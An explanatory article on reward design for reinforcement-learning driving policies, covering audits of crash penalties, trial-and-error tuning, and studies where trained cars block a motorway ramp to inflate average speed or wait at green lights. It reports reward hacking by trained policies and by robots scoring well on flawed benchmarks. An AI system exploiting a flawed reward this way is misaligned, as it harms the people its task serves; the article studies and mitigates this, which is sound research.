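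However, large crash penalties can hinder training. An untrained policy crashes often, so it may learn that it scores better by not moving, and then it never learns to drive. In the 10 km example, a policy that crashes every 2 km earns 20 points between crashes, so it scores better by staying parked if the crash penalty is above 20.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives well enough. Alternatively, they can fix the true penalty in advance, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves, so that the policy ends up training on the true reward. Once the policy crashes only once every 1,000 km, the penalty can rise to almost 10,000 before parking becomes the better choice.

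Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and its last stages may be difficult. If a crash happens once in a million kilometres, almost every batch of training drives contains no crashes, and a single crash with a penalty of 10 million would outweigh everything else in its batch. CaRL, a later training system, has a small crash penalty by design.

### Loopholes, missing outcomes and double counting

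When a trained policy shows a bad habit, a designer can check for a loophole in the reward. The designer estimates the return of a drive with the habit, then of the same drive changed as little as possible to remove the habit. If the second return is lower, the reward probably encourages the habit. Knox and colleagues give the rally car's preference for the middle of the track as an example. In the driving papers, they found no catastrophic loopholes, such as circling to collect progress points, perhaps because the designers had already removed them during tuning.

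The fifth check is whether the reward leaves out outcomes that matter, since training does not optimize a policy for outcomes missing from its reward. Knox and colleagues count progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on the outside world among the outcomes that matter. They judged that each of the ten rewards lacked at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

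It can be hard to tell whether a reward covers an outcome. The crowd reward subtracts 0.1 for every step in which the car accelerates or brakes, however hard. This term is meant to encourage smooth driving but, like the square-root penalty in Kumar and colleagues' controller, it favours short, hard stops. Progress is also hard to measure. If it is defined as the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second service.

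The sixth check is whether any outcome enters the reward twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both include the damage to the car, and the designer can't tell from the weights how much a collision lowers the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs. The designer can then drop repairs from the collision penalty, because the other term already includes them.

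### Tuning by trial and error

The seventh check is about how designers arrive at their rewards. All eight author teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, observed the result, changed the weights or terms, and retrained until they were satisfied with the policy.

A reward designed by trial and error may work only with the algorithm, training time and test scenes that the designer used. If researchers use it to compare algorithms, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune hints kept separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when a policy's behaviour changes their understanding of what they want.

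Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, in which it was not hungry.

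Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they chose, so a different reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. And 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not solve the task. For example, if the reward is as high for quenched thirst as for a full stomach, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judge each action on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. The same mistake could explain some of the driving rewards that rank a crash above parking. In the roundabout task, the crash penalty of 10 points is twice the 5 points that the car can earn in one step, but far less than the 625 points that the car earns in the 125 steps before the crash.

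The eighth check is whether the designers describe the task fully enough for others to repeat such a calculation. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. The length of the time step alone can change the results of the other checks. If a car receives a fixed reward per step, halving the step doubles the reward it collects on a trip but leaves the crash penalty the same.

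### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards in their 2024 literature review. They consider the eight checks hard to apply by hand because driving is so complex that a person cannot realistically verify that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour. They call for an automatic framework and suggest building it on programs that generate critical traffic scenes.

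*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a related tool that searches for traffic scenes that reveal flaws in a proposed reward, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with a simulated designer, this search led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or by apparent difficulty. In one of the scenes it found, the automated car crashed on a road with only two other cars, a failure that a designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

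Other researchers have turned the comparison of rankings into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank pairs of drives and then rank the same pairs by their returns. If there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping does not change it. In the driving example, arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes once has an average return of 4, so this reward ranks it above parking. Arriving, parking, crashing and this policy form six pairs. If a person ranks the policy below parking but otherwise agrees with the reward, five pairs match and the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The score gives every pair the same weight,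 so it can be fairly high even when there is a serious disagreement about safety.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people choose weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained with their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% if not. These averages are imprecise because the groups had only six and five members. Tuning was still laborious, and even practitioners who saw the score changed the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this produced more distinct driving styles than the standard method of learning from preferences.

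Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes a reward, a program trains policies on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. One of them, CARD, tests whether a new reward ranks successful earlier attempts above failed ones before it trains a policy on that reward.

The comparison covers simulated robots rather than cars. High scores often came with strange behaviour. In walking and crawling tasks, nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A check that ranks successes above failures cannot catch such behaviour if the benchmark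 counts it as a success.

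## Automated cars that block a motorway merge to raise average speed

The rewards that Knox and colleagues audited mostly score one car's drive. Researchers also train small groups of automated cars to improve traffic for everyone around them, which requires a reward that combines many drivers' experiences into one number. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when that number is a plausible substitute for what the designer wants. The automated cars learned to block a motorway ramp when the substitute was average speed.

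### The merge and its substitute rewards

In the simulated merge, cars from a ramp try to join a motorway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that approximates human driving. A car speeds up when the road ahead is clear and brakes when it gets too close to the car in front. A single policy sets the acceleration of each of the few automated cars, based on the positions and speeds of all the automated cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them.

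The true reward favours a short average commute and also has terms for acceleration and headway. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a later version of the task, in which the three terms have weights of 1, 1 and 0.1.

Pan and colleagues trained policies on three substitutes for this reward. One replaces commute time with average speed. The second measures speed only near the merge, as a designer with few road sensors might. The third keeps the right terms but penalises acceleration too little, so it undervalues comfort.

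### Why a blocked ramp raises average speed

Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and 5 on the ramp, each with 600 metres to go. If the ramp cars merge, the motorway cars have to brake for them, and all 25 travel at 10 metres per second. The average speed is 10, and everyone arrives after 60 seconds.

Now suppose the first car on the ramp is automated and stops, forcing the four cars behind it to stop too. The motorway cars no longer brake for merging cars and travel at 15 metres per second. The average speed rises to 12 metres per second, although a fifth of the cars are stationary. If a fifth of the cars stand still, the average rises whenever the others travel more than 25% faster than the previous average.

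The motorway cars now arrive after 40 seconds, but the ramp cars don't arrive at all. After ten minutes the average travel time is 152 seconds, and it grows by 12 seconds for every further minute the ramp stays blocked. Average speed doesn't reflect this growing delay because a stopped car's speed counts as zero however long it waits. The ramp also holds a limited number of cars, which limits how far a queue can lower the average.

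The acceleration penalty does little to discourage cars from blocking the merge. A stationary car has no acceleration, and the motorway cars have less reason to brake, so everyone's ride is smooth by the usual comfort measures.

### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy's neural network, using average speed as the reward. Cars controlled by small networks merged into the traffic. Beyond a certain network size, the cars stopped on the ramp instead, and the true reward dropped sharply while average speed rose. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. A similar change occurred when they rewarded speed only near the merge.

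These jumps make it risky to judge a reward by how small policies behave under it. A designer who tested average speed as the reward on small policies would have seen cars merge normally, with no gradual decline to extrapolate from. The study also covered a road bottleneck, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Across all its environments, the true reward fell with five of the nine substitute rewards, abruptly in four of those cases.

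Network size was only one of four measures of capability, and Pan and colleagues tested each of the other three in a single environment:

| Capability | Environment | Substitute reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| Longer training | Atari game | Rose | Fell |
| More accurate infection data | Epidemic | No clear change | Tended to fall |

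The study varied the precision of control by rounding the car's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. It therefore does not show whether longer training makes a policy more likely to block the ramp.

The weak acceleration penalty did not cause the same drop in true reward as networks grew. Even with too little weight on comfort, the policy still has to get every car to its destination. But when Pan and colleagues later sorted policies to test detectors, they still classed 7 of the 10 trained with this reward as problematic. These results can both be true if the policies drove too roughly at every network size.

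### Detecting bad policies by their actions

Since the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy without it. Their detectors compare the unknown policy with a trusted one of moderate quality by measuring, at each step, the distance between the two policies' probabilities for the next action. Two detectors average this distance over a drive, using different distance measures, and the third takes its range. Each flags the unknown policy if the result is too large.

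A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 76% to 81% for the weak acceleration penalty, 57% to 75% for speed near the merge, and 53% to 71% for average speed. The 81% is less certain than it looks, because 7 bad and 3 good policies form only 21 pairs, of which the detector ordered 17 correctly.

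Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the two that average the distance performed close to chance on the substitute reward that led to the blocked ramp. This may be because the actions look ordinary, since a car parked on the ramp chooses zero acceleration, just as a car cruising on the motorway does.

### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

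J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. The merge example meets this condition. Let π be the policy of merging and π′ the policy of blocking the ramp. Switching from π to π′ raises average speed from 10 to 12, but it also raises average travel time from 60 to 152 seconds. The return for travel time is the negative of that average, so it falls from −60 to −152.

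The too-small acceleration penalty also meets the definition. Suppose one policy takes 60 seconds with 10 units of discomfort and another takes 58 seconds with 14 units. If a unit of discomfort should count as much as a second, the returns are −70 and −72, and the gentler policy is better. If the reward gives discomfort only a tenth of that weight, the returns are −61 and −59.4, and the rougher policy wins. Under the definition, this two-point loss is in the same category as a ramp that never clears.

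This condition is so strict that almost every substitute reward fails it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. To illustrate the proof, suppose two rewards never conflict, so that they share a best and a worst policy. At the start of each drive, a car picks the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as this mixture with λ = 0.6 under the first reward, and as much as the mixture with λ = 0.8 under the second. The mixture with λ = 0.7 is then better than the third policy under the first reward but worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never conflict. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank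 all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with low average speed and excellent commute times counts as evidence of hackability, even though training on speed would be unlikely to find it. A hackable reward also may not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest ignoring disagreements that lower the true reward by less than some amount ε. If ε were above 2 points, the weak comfort penalty in the example would no longer count as hackable.

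The theorem does not apply to a small enough set of policies. If policies that stop on the ramp were excluded, average speed and commute time might rank the rest in the same order. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or stop maximising a reward altogether.

### A correlation that holds only in ordinary traffic

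Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer would choose average speed because high speeds go with short commutes in ordinary traffic. They therefore define a proxy reward as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

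Unlike the previous definition, this one has a threshold. A policy that does better than the reference has not hacked the reward, even if it falls short of the best possible commute.

The reference policy for the merge is a neural network trained to copy IDM, a formula for human driving, rather than recordings of human drivers. Under this policy, average speed and commute time are clearly correlated. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data contain almost no blocked ramps, and the correlation can't be used to predict how a blocked ramp affects commute time. Training then rewards any behavior that raises average speed, including blocking the ramp.

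Pan and colleagues had measured a negative correlation between the same two rewards in the merge, but they compared returns across their own policies instead of sampling situations from a model of human driving. A designer who cites a correlation to support a reward therefore has to say whose driving it was measured on.

### Staying near the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by penalising the policy for leaving familiar situations. They compare occupancy measures: the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. If μ is the occupancy measure of the new policy and μ₀ that of the reference, the chi-squared divergence between them is

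χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1,

summed over all combinations. Training then maximises

average substitute reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the substitute reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if this objective exceeds its value for the reference policy, the true reward has improved too. The proof requires that the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters.

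A simplified example shows why it helps to compare occupancy and not just actions. The reference policy spends 1% of its time stationary on the ramp, and when stationary it has a 10% chance of moving off at each step. A new policy never moves off. The KL divergence between their actions is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 per step, however rarely the reference policy stops. The chi-squared divergence of occupancy is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. If the reference policy spends only 0.1% of its time stationary, the chi-squared divergence rises to 999, while the KL divergence of occupancy rises only from 4.6 to 6.9.

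Neither quantity can be calculated exactly in a simulator with continuous positions and speeds. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' driving apart and estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ from its output. They then subtract a penalty based on this ratio from the reward at each step and train with PPO. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

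| Training in the merge | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2,280 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions | −1,330 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on actions | −1,290 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on occupancy | −1,250 |
| Average speed, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1,150 |
| True reward | −930 |

Without a penalty, the policy did 25 times worse than the reference policy, even though training started from it. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, it achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. With the ordinary KL penalty on actions, it achieved 70%, so in this task the choice of penalty matters far less than having one. The difference between the penalties was larger in the blood glucose and epidemic tasks, where penalties on actions improved little or not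 at all on the reference policy.

The strength of the penalty is critical. The best value for chi-squared occupancy was 0.00004. At half that value, the median was still −1,350, but the standard deviation across runs was 30,280, which suggests that the ramp stayed blocked in some runs. At a quarter of it, the median fell to −54,350. Too strong a penalty is less dangerous. At five times the best value, the policy still beat the reference but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

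The formula for λ is of limited help. With σ = 0.0002, it gives the best λ at a correlation of 0.98. At a correlation of 0.3 it gives 0.00019, which is safe but close to the strongest setting tested. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best λ by looking at the true reward, and Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot do this.

### Later work on the same merge

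Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still entered situations that the reference policy never enters. They attribute this to the network that tells the policies apart, which received too few training updates to recognise unfamiliar driving. Giving it more updates made this much less common.

Liu and colleagues' own method trains the policy for the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the substitute, rather than relying on the substitute alone. The resulting penalty resembles the earlier one but leaves out the part of the shift in behaviour that the gain in substitute reward already explains. In the merge and epidemic tasks, they tested the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards for each level of correlation. Their method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

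A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. It had the best worst-case performance when that assumption held, but did less well when the test reward contained terms missing from training. In the merge, the missing term is commute time, and a designer who has not thought of it gains little from guarding against every possible weighting of speed, acceleration and headway.

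Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward. They train a policy on the flawed reward, then show a person pairs of drives, one from this policy and one from a reference policy. In the merge, the person would see a blocked ramp next to ordinary traffic and prefer the ordinary traffic. A neural network learns from these choices to correct the reward, mostly by lowering it for what happens in the rejected drives, and the cycle repeats.

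On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the comparisons came from a simulated person who knew the true reward. A real observer would have to watch the ramp long enough to notice that no cars were merging from it.

Some recent merge rewards count waiting cars directly. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues on the motorway before the merge and in the acceleration lane, and includes a comfort term with a threshold of 2.6 metres per second squared. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers traffic signals that hold cars on a ramp, so its reward has to penalise blockades without ruling out useful delays. At each step, the reward adds the speeds at, before and after the merge, each as a share of free-flow speed, with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.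 It subtracts penalties for crowded lanes and a penalty that reaches 1 point when the ramp is full. A further penalty, with a weight of 20, begins when the queue exceeds 90% of the ramp's capacity.

Below that threshold, a policy can still earn more reward by letting a long queue form. A queue at 90% of capacity subtracts 0.9 points per step, but raising speeds in all three zones by 30% of free-flow speed adds those points back. Queue length is also an imperfect measure of delay. A ten-car queue gets the same penalty whether each car waits about a minute, because ten leave every minute, or about 100 minutes, because one leaves every ten minutes. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) uses a reward that reflects commute time more closely. It includes average speeds on the motorway and the merging lane, but it also subtracts the cumulative time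 that vehicles spend below a minimum speed, so the penalty for a blocked ramp grows the longer the blockage lasts.

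## Why a many-term reward taught cars to wait at green lights

The reward for the cars at the merge covered everyone's traffic, but a car rewarded only for its own driving can also learn to stand still. In the CARLA simulator, some of these cars waited at green lights. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) traced this behavior to a popular reward with many added terms and replaced it with one based mainly on progress along the route.

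### Roach and its desired speed

The older reward belongs to Roach, a driving policy that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained with PPO and described in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. Roach sees the road from above, as an image drawn from the simulator's exact data, and sets steering and acceleration ten times per second. Its reward at each step is

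r = 1 − |v − v*|/6 − 0.5d − |α| − 0.1c − E.

Here v is the car's speed and v* is the desired speed, both in metres per second. The car is d metres from the centre of the planned lane and at an angle of α radians to the lane. The steering term c is 1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the last step, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to stop the car from weaving and is the only term that concerns comfort. E is 0 until the drive ends, when it becomes 1 + v for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign, and 1 for straying more than 3.5 metres from the lane or standing still for more than 90 seconds.

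Hand-written rules set the desired speed at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) on a clear road. When a hazard detector reports an obstacle or a red light ahead, the desired speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, down to zero. This gives an untrained policy feedback at every step, and Zhang and colleagues found that it helped training substantially.

But the policy also learns the detector's mistakes. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector had counted them as obstacles during training. It tended to collide after right turns because the detector covers only about 40 degrees and misses road users on the right. Zhang and colleagues recommended using a better detector, or a less artificial reward that doesn't need one.

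### Waiting for the next red

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns 1 point per step, as much as a car driving perfectly on an open road. When the light turns green, the desired speed jumps to 6 and the stationary car earns nothing until the next red. In CARLA, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car misses few points by staying still.

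Suppose the light will stay green for 3 more seconds and then be red for 30. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth about 70 points. A perfect driver who drives on would earn 1 point per step, worth 100 in total. A beginner who drives 1.5 metres per second too slowly and 0.3 metres off centre earns 0.6 per step, worth 60 in total even before any collisions. Waiting is therefore the better choice for the beginner but not for the perfect driver. The 90-second limit hardly matters, because a penalty 900 steps away is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of its value.

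This fits what Jaeger and colleagues saw when they retrained Roach. After about 2 million steps, one policy waited at a green light. In many training runs this behavior later disappeared, but the finished policies still slowed down before green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second, then sped up to 5 after passing the light. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to catch the next red. Slowing could also be a precaution, since the light might change just as the car reaches it, and running a red ends the drive.

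The position term also causes problems. A route planner fixes in advance where the car changes lanes, and the drive ends if the car strays too far from the planned lane. Roach therefore had to change lanes at that spot even if another car was in the way, and it often collided.

### Progress as the source of reward

The reward for CaRL, the new policy, is

r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in this step. Each factor p is 1 if the car keeps to a rule and smaller if it does not. Collisions, red-light violations and other serious infractions end the drive, so the car can't collect any more progress. The terminal penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

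Jaeger and colleagues base this design on three principles. First, the total reward is finite. A route is worth 100 points however long the car takes, so the car gains nothing by waiting at a light. Second, the reward specifies what the car should do but not how, so it can't include a desired speed computed by a hand-written planner. Third, the drive that earns the most reward also scores highest on the benchmark's metric.

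That metric is the CARLA driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, so a complete drive without infractions scores 100. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), for example, each collision multiplies the factor by 0.6, so a car that covers 80% of a route and collides once scores 48.

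CaRL's reward does not strictly follow the second principle. Outside intersections, one factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 on the lane marking, which Knox and colleagues would count as shaping. Jaeger and colleagues kept this factor because without it the policy drove anywhere on the road surface, regardless of lanes. The factor uses the nearest lane, so the car can still choose which lane to drive in.

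CaRL's policy followed the planned lane most of the time even when the reward no longer encouraged it, while the input image still showed the planned route everywhere. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside intersections. The policy learned to choose lanes for itself but sometimes took wrong turns. Missing highway exits remains one of its two main failures, along with being hit by cars that run red lights.

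### A comfort factor that never reaches zero

CaRL checks six comfort limits. If the car exceeds n of them, the comfort factor is

p = 1 − 0.5 · n/6,

so it never falls below 0.5. An untrained policy jerks the controls almost constantly. If the factor could reach zero, it would cancel nearly all the progress that the policy makes by chance, and PPO would have no rewarded actions to reinforce. Other factors can reach zero, including those for leaving the permitted lanes and for driving 8 km/h over the speed limit, because even a beginner avoids these some of the time.

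A factor that multiplies progress has little effect on a slow car, so CaRL applies the comfort factor for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, after each violation. At the trained policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car covers about 23% of a 1 km training route in that time, so exceeding one comfort limit reduces its reward by 1.9 points. This is more than the terminal penalty for a collision, although a collision also loses the car the reward for the rest of the route.

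The limits themselves are loose in CARLA and much tighter in nuPlan, a second simulator, which replays recorded traffic:

| Quantity | Limits in CARLA | Limits in nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | −20 to 10 | −4.05 to 2.40 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | ±9 | ±4.89 |
| Jerk, all directions (m/s³) | ±30 | ±8.37 |
| Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | ±30 | ±4.13 |
| Yaw rate, or turning speed (rad/s) | ±1.0 | ±0.95 |
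| Yaw acceleration (rad/s²) | ±3.0 | ±1.93 |

The nuPlan limits come from human drives. CARLA has no such reference data for its simulated cars, so Jaeger and colleagues set wide limits that the policy could easily meet. Their braking limit of 20 metres per second squared is about twice the acceleration of gravity, harder than an ordinary car can brake. Their jerk limit of 30 is twenty times Kumar and colleagues' comfort limit. The CARLA term therefore penalises only violent driving, and Jaeger and colleagues concede that the result might not be comfortable in a real car. The driving score doesn't measure comfort, so it can't show whether the term worked.

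### Four times the mini-batch

PPO splits each batch of driving into mini-batches and adjusts the network once for each. A larger mini-batch averages over more steps, which makes each adjustment less random. It also lets designers spread the work over many simulators and processors.

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps. They tested the policies on longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the driving score across five training runs with different random seeds, each tested three times.

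| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The hints in Roach's reward helped with the small mini-batch, but with the large one, the policy trained on them stood still on many routes. Under Roach's reward, a car standing on a clear road in the middle of its lane earns 0 points per step. A policy still learning to steer, driving at 2 metres per second and one metre off centre, earns 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17. It has to get through this stage before driving earns more than standing still. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, where every small change to the policy lowers the return, although a large one would raise it. Under CaRL's reward, a standing car also earns 0, but clumsy progress earns slightly more.

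Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that small mini-batches add enough randomness to push the policy out of a local optimum, while large ones smooth the adjustments and leave it there. Another possible reason is that the policy was adjusted fewer times. To enlarge the mini-batch, they collected four times as much driving before each round of adjustments, which cut the number of adjustments over 10 million steps from about 156,000 to about 39,000. At the end of training, the Roach policy had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. CaRL's policy improved with the same reduction, so fewer adjustments don't by themselves ruin training. Longer runs with Roach's reward would help separate the two explanations.

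The rewards produced similar scores when each was used with its best mini-batch size. CaRL's lead of 38 to 34 is small compared with the spread across five runs. CaRL's main advantage is that it allows much larger training runs. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, it reached 64 ± 2, averaged over three runs. Roach with its original settings scored 22 ± 14, but it had a thirtieth of the training data and a much shorter view of the road, so the reward accounts for only part of that gap.

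### The opposite result in nuPlan

In nuPlan, each drive lasts 15 seconds and starts from a real recording. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort, but collisions and other serious failures set it to zero. After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other road users repeated their recorded paths and 90.6 when IDM controlled the other cars. The best earlier purely learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, while PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules, scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary across training runs.

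They then tried a reward in nuPlan that adds progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the ratio 5 : 5 : 4 : 2, as the nuPlan score does. With twice as much training, this version beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, scoring 93.9 and 93.1. Its comfort score in replayed traffic rose from 89.1 to 97.1. The extra training may explain some of the gain, but the additive reward also gives comfort a fixed eighth of the total, whereas exceeding one comfort limit under the original reward removes only a twelfth of the progress points.

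In early tests in CARLA, the same additive reward made driving worse. A stationary car collects the points for time to collision, speed and comfort, which make up 11/16 of the total, so moving adds risk for little extra reward. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, and if it stops, a replayed car may run into it, so the policy stops standing still early in training. Whether the added terms keep the car stationary therefore depends on how training drives begin as well as on the formula.

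### Later tests of simple and shaped rewards

Results since then are mixed. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, kept Roach's reward but changed what the policy controls. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route, and a conventional planner turns these into a smooth path that the car can physically follow. On two older CARLA benchmarks, this policy did better than both Roach and the published version of CaRL. The planner takes over much of the steering, which the Roach policy had failed to learn with large mini-batches. The result shows that a shaped reward can still produce strong driving when the policy has an easier task, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

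Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, applied CaRL's reward to a model that drives from camera images. After learning to imitate expert drives, the model scored 18.4 on longest6 v2. After further training with PPO, it scored 12.7 with a mini-batch of 256, 25.3 with 1,024 and 39.9 with 4,096. The runs with larger mini-batches also had more training steps (10, 40 and 100 million, respectively), so either change could have caused the improvement. Shi and colleagues did not train on a shaped reward for comparison.

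The results on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, include a comfort score. A closely related model trained only by imitation scored 85.1 for driving and 33.7 for comfort. The version of CLEAR built on the same vision-language model scored 85.9 and 31.1. Progress-based training thus slightly improved the driving but made the ride slightly rougher, as one might expect from loose comfort limits.

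Some designers have added more hints instead of removing them. *CORAL* (2026) rewards the car for stopping correctly at a red light and for moving off on green, which addresses Roach's failure directly. It also penalises changes in the controls and simultaneous use of the accelerator and brake, and it changes the weights of its terms between training stages. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares a simple reward with a complex one in self-play, using identical networks.

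On longest6 v2, a planner trained by imitation now outscores those trained with either reward. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a driving score of 74.7 for this planner, compared with 64 for CaRL. Most of the difference is in route completion, which is 98.8% for the imitation planner and 82% for CaRL.

### A crash halfway scores 49 points

CaRL's reward can rank a crash above a parked car, so it fails the test that Knox and colleagues proposed. RC is a percentage, so a whole route is worth 100 points and a terminal penalty of 1 equals one hundredth of the route. If the car keeps to all the soft rules, a crash halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49 points. A parked car returns 0, because the drive ends after 90 seconds and no penalty applies. If RC were a fraction, the crash would return 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and rank below parking.

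With the actual units, parking is not the better choice at any crash rate, because even a car that crashes halfway through every trip gets more reward than one that never leaves. On 1 km routes with one crash per 1,000 km, driving and parking would get equal reward only if T were about 100,000. The driving score also ranks a car that crashes above a parked one. With a factor of 0.6 per collision, a car that finishes the route after one collision scores 60 and a parked car scores 0, so aligning the reward with the driving score does not correct the ranking.

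Jaeger and colleagues chose a small penalty so that an untrained policy does not lose points for starting to drive. On a 1 km route, a car that breaks no other rule makes up for a penalty of T = 1 after ten metres. With T = 100, it would have to complete the whole route without crashing, so an untrained policy would score higher by staying parked. To discourage crashes, they rely on the car losing the chance to make further progress.

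Discounting removes most of that loss from the training signal. At 16.4 km/h on a 1 km route, the car earns 0.046 points per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its future progress is worth only about 4.6 points. A crash therefore loses the car 5.6 points. Waiting for one second loses it 0.44 points, because everything that follows counts about 10% less. When a pedestrian might be hidden behind a parked van, driving on scores better than waiting a second if the risk of a crash is below 0.44/5.6, or about 8%. With T = 100, the limit would be 0.4%.

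Another factor protects more strongly against visible hazards. If a one-second forecast shows the car overlapping with another road user, CaRL halves the reward for progress during the next 50 seconds. The discounted loss is about 2.3 points, more than twice the terminal penalty for an actual collision. This may help explain why CaRL had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach, though the longer view and the extra training also contributed.

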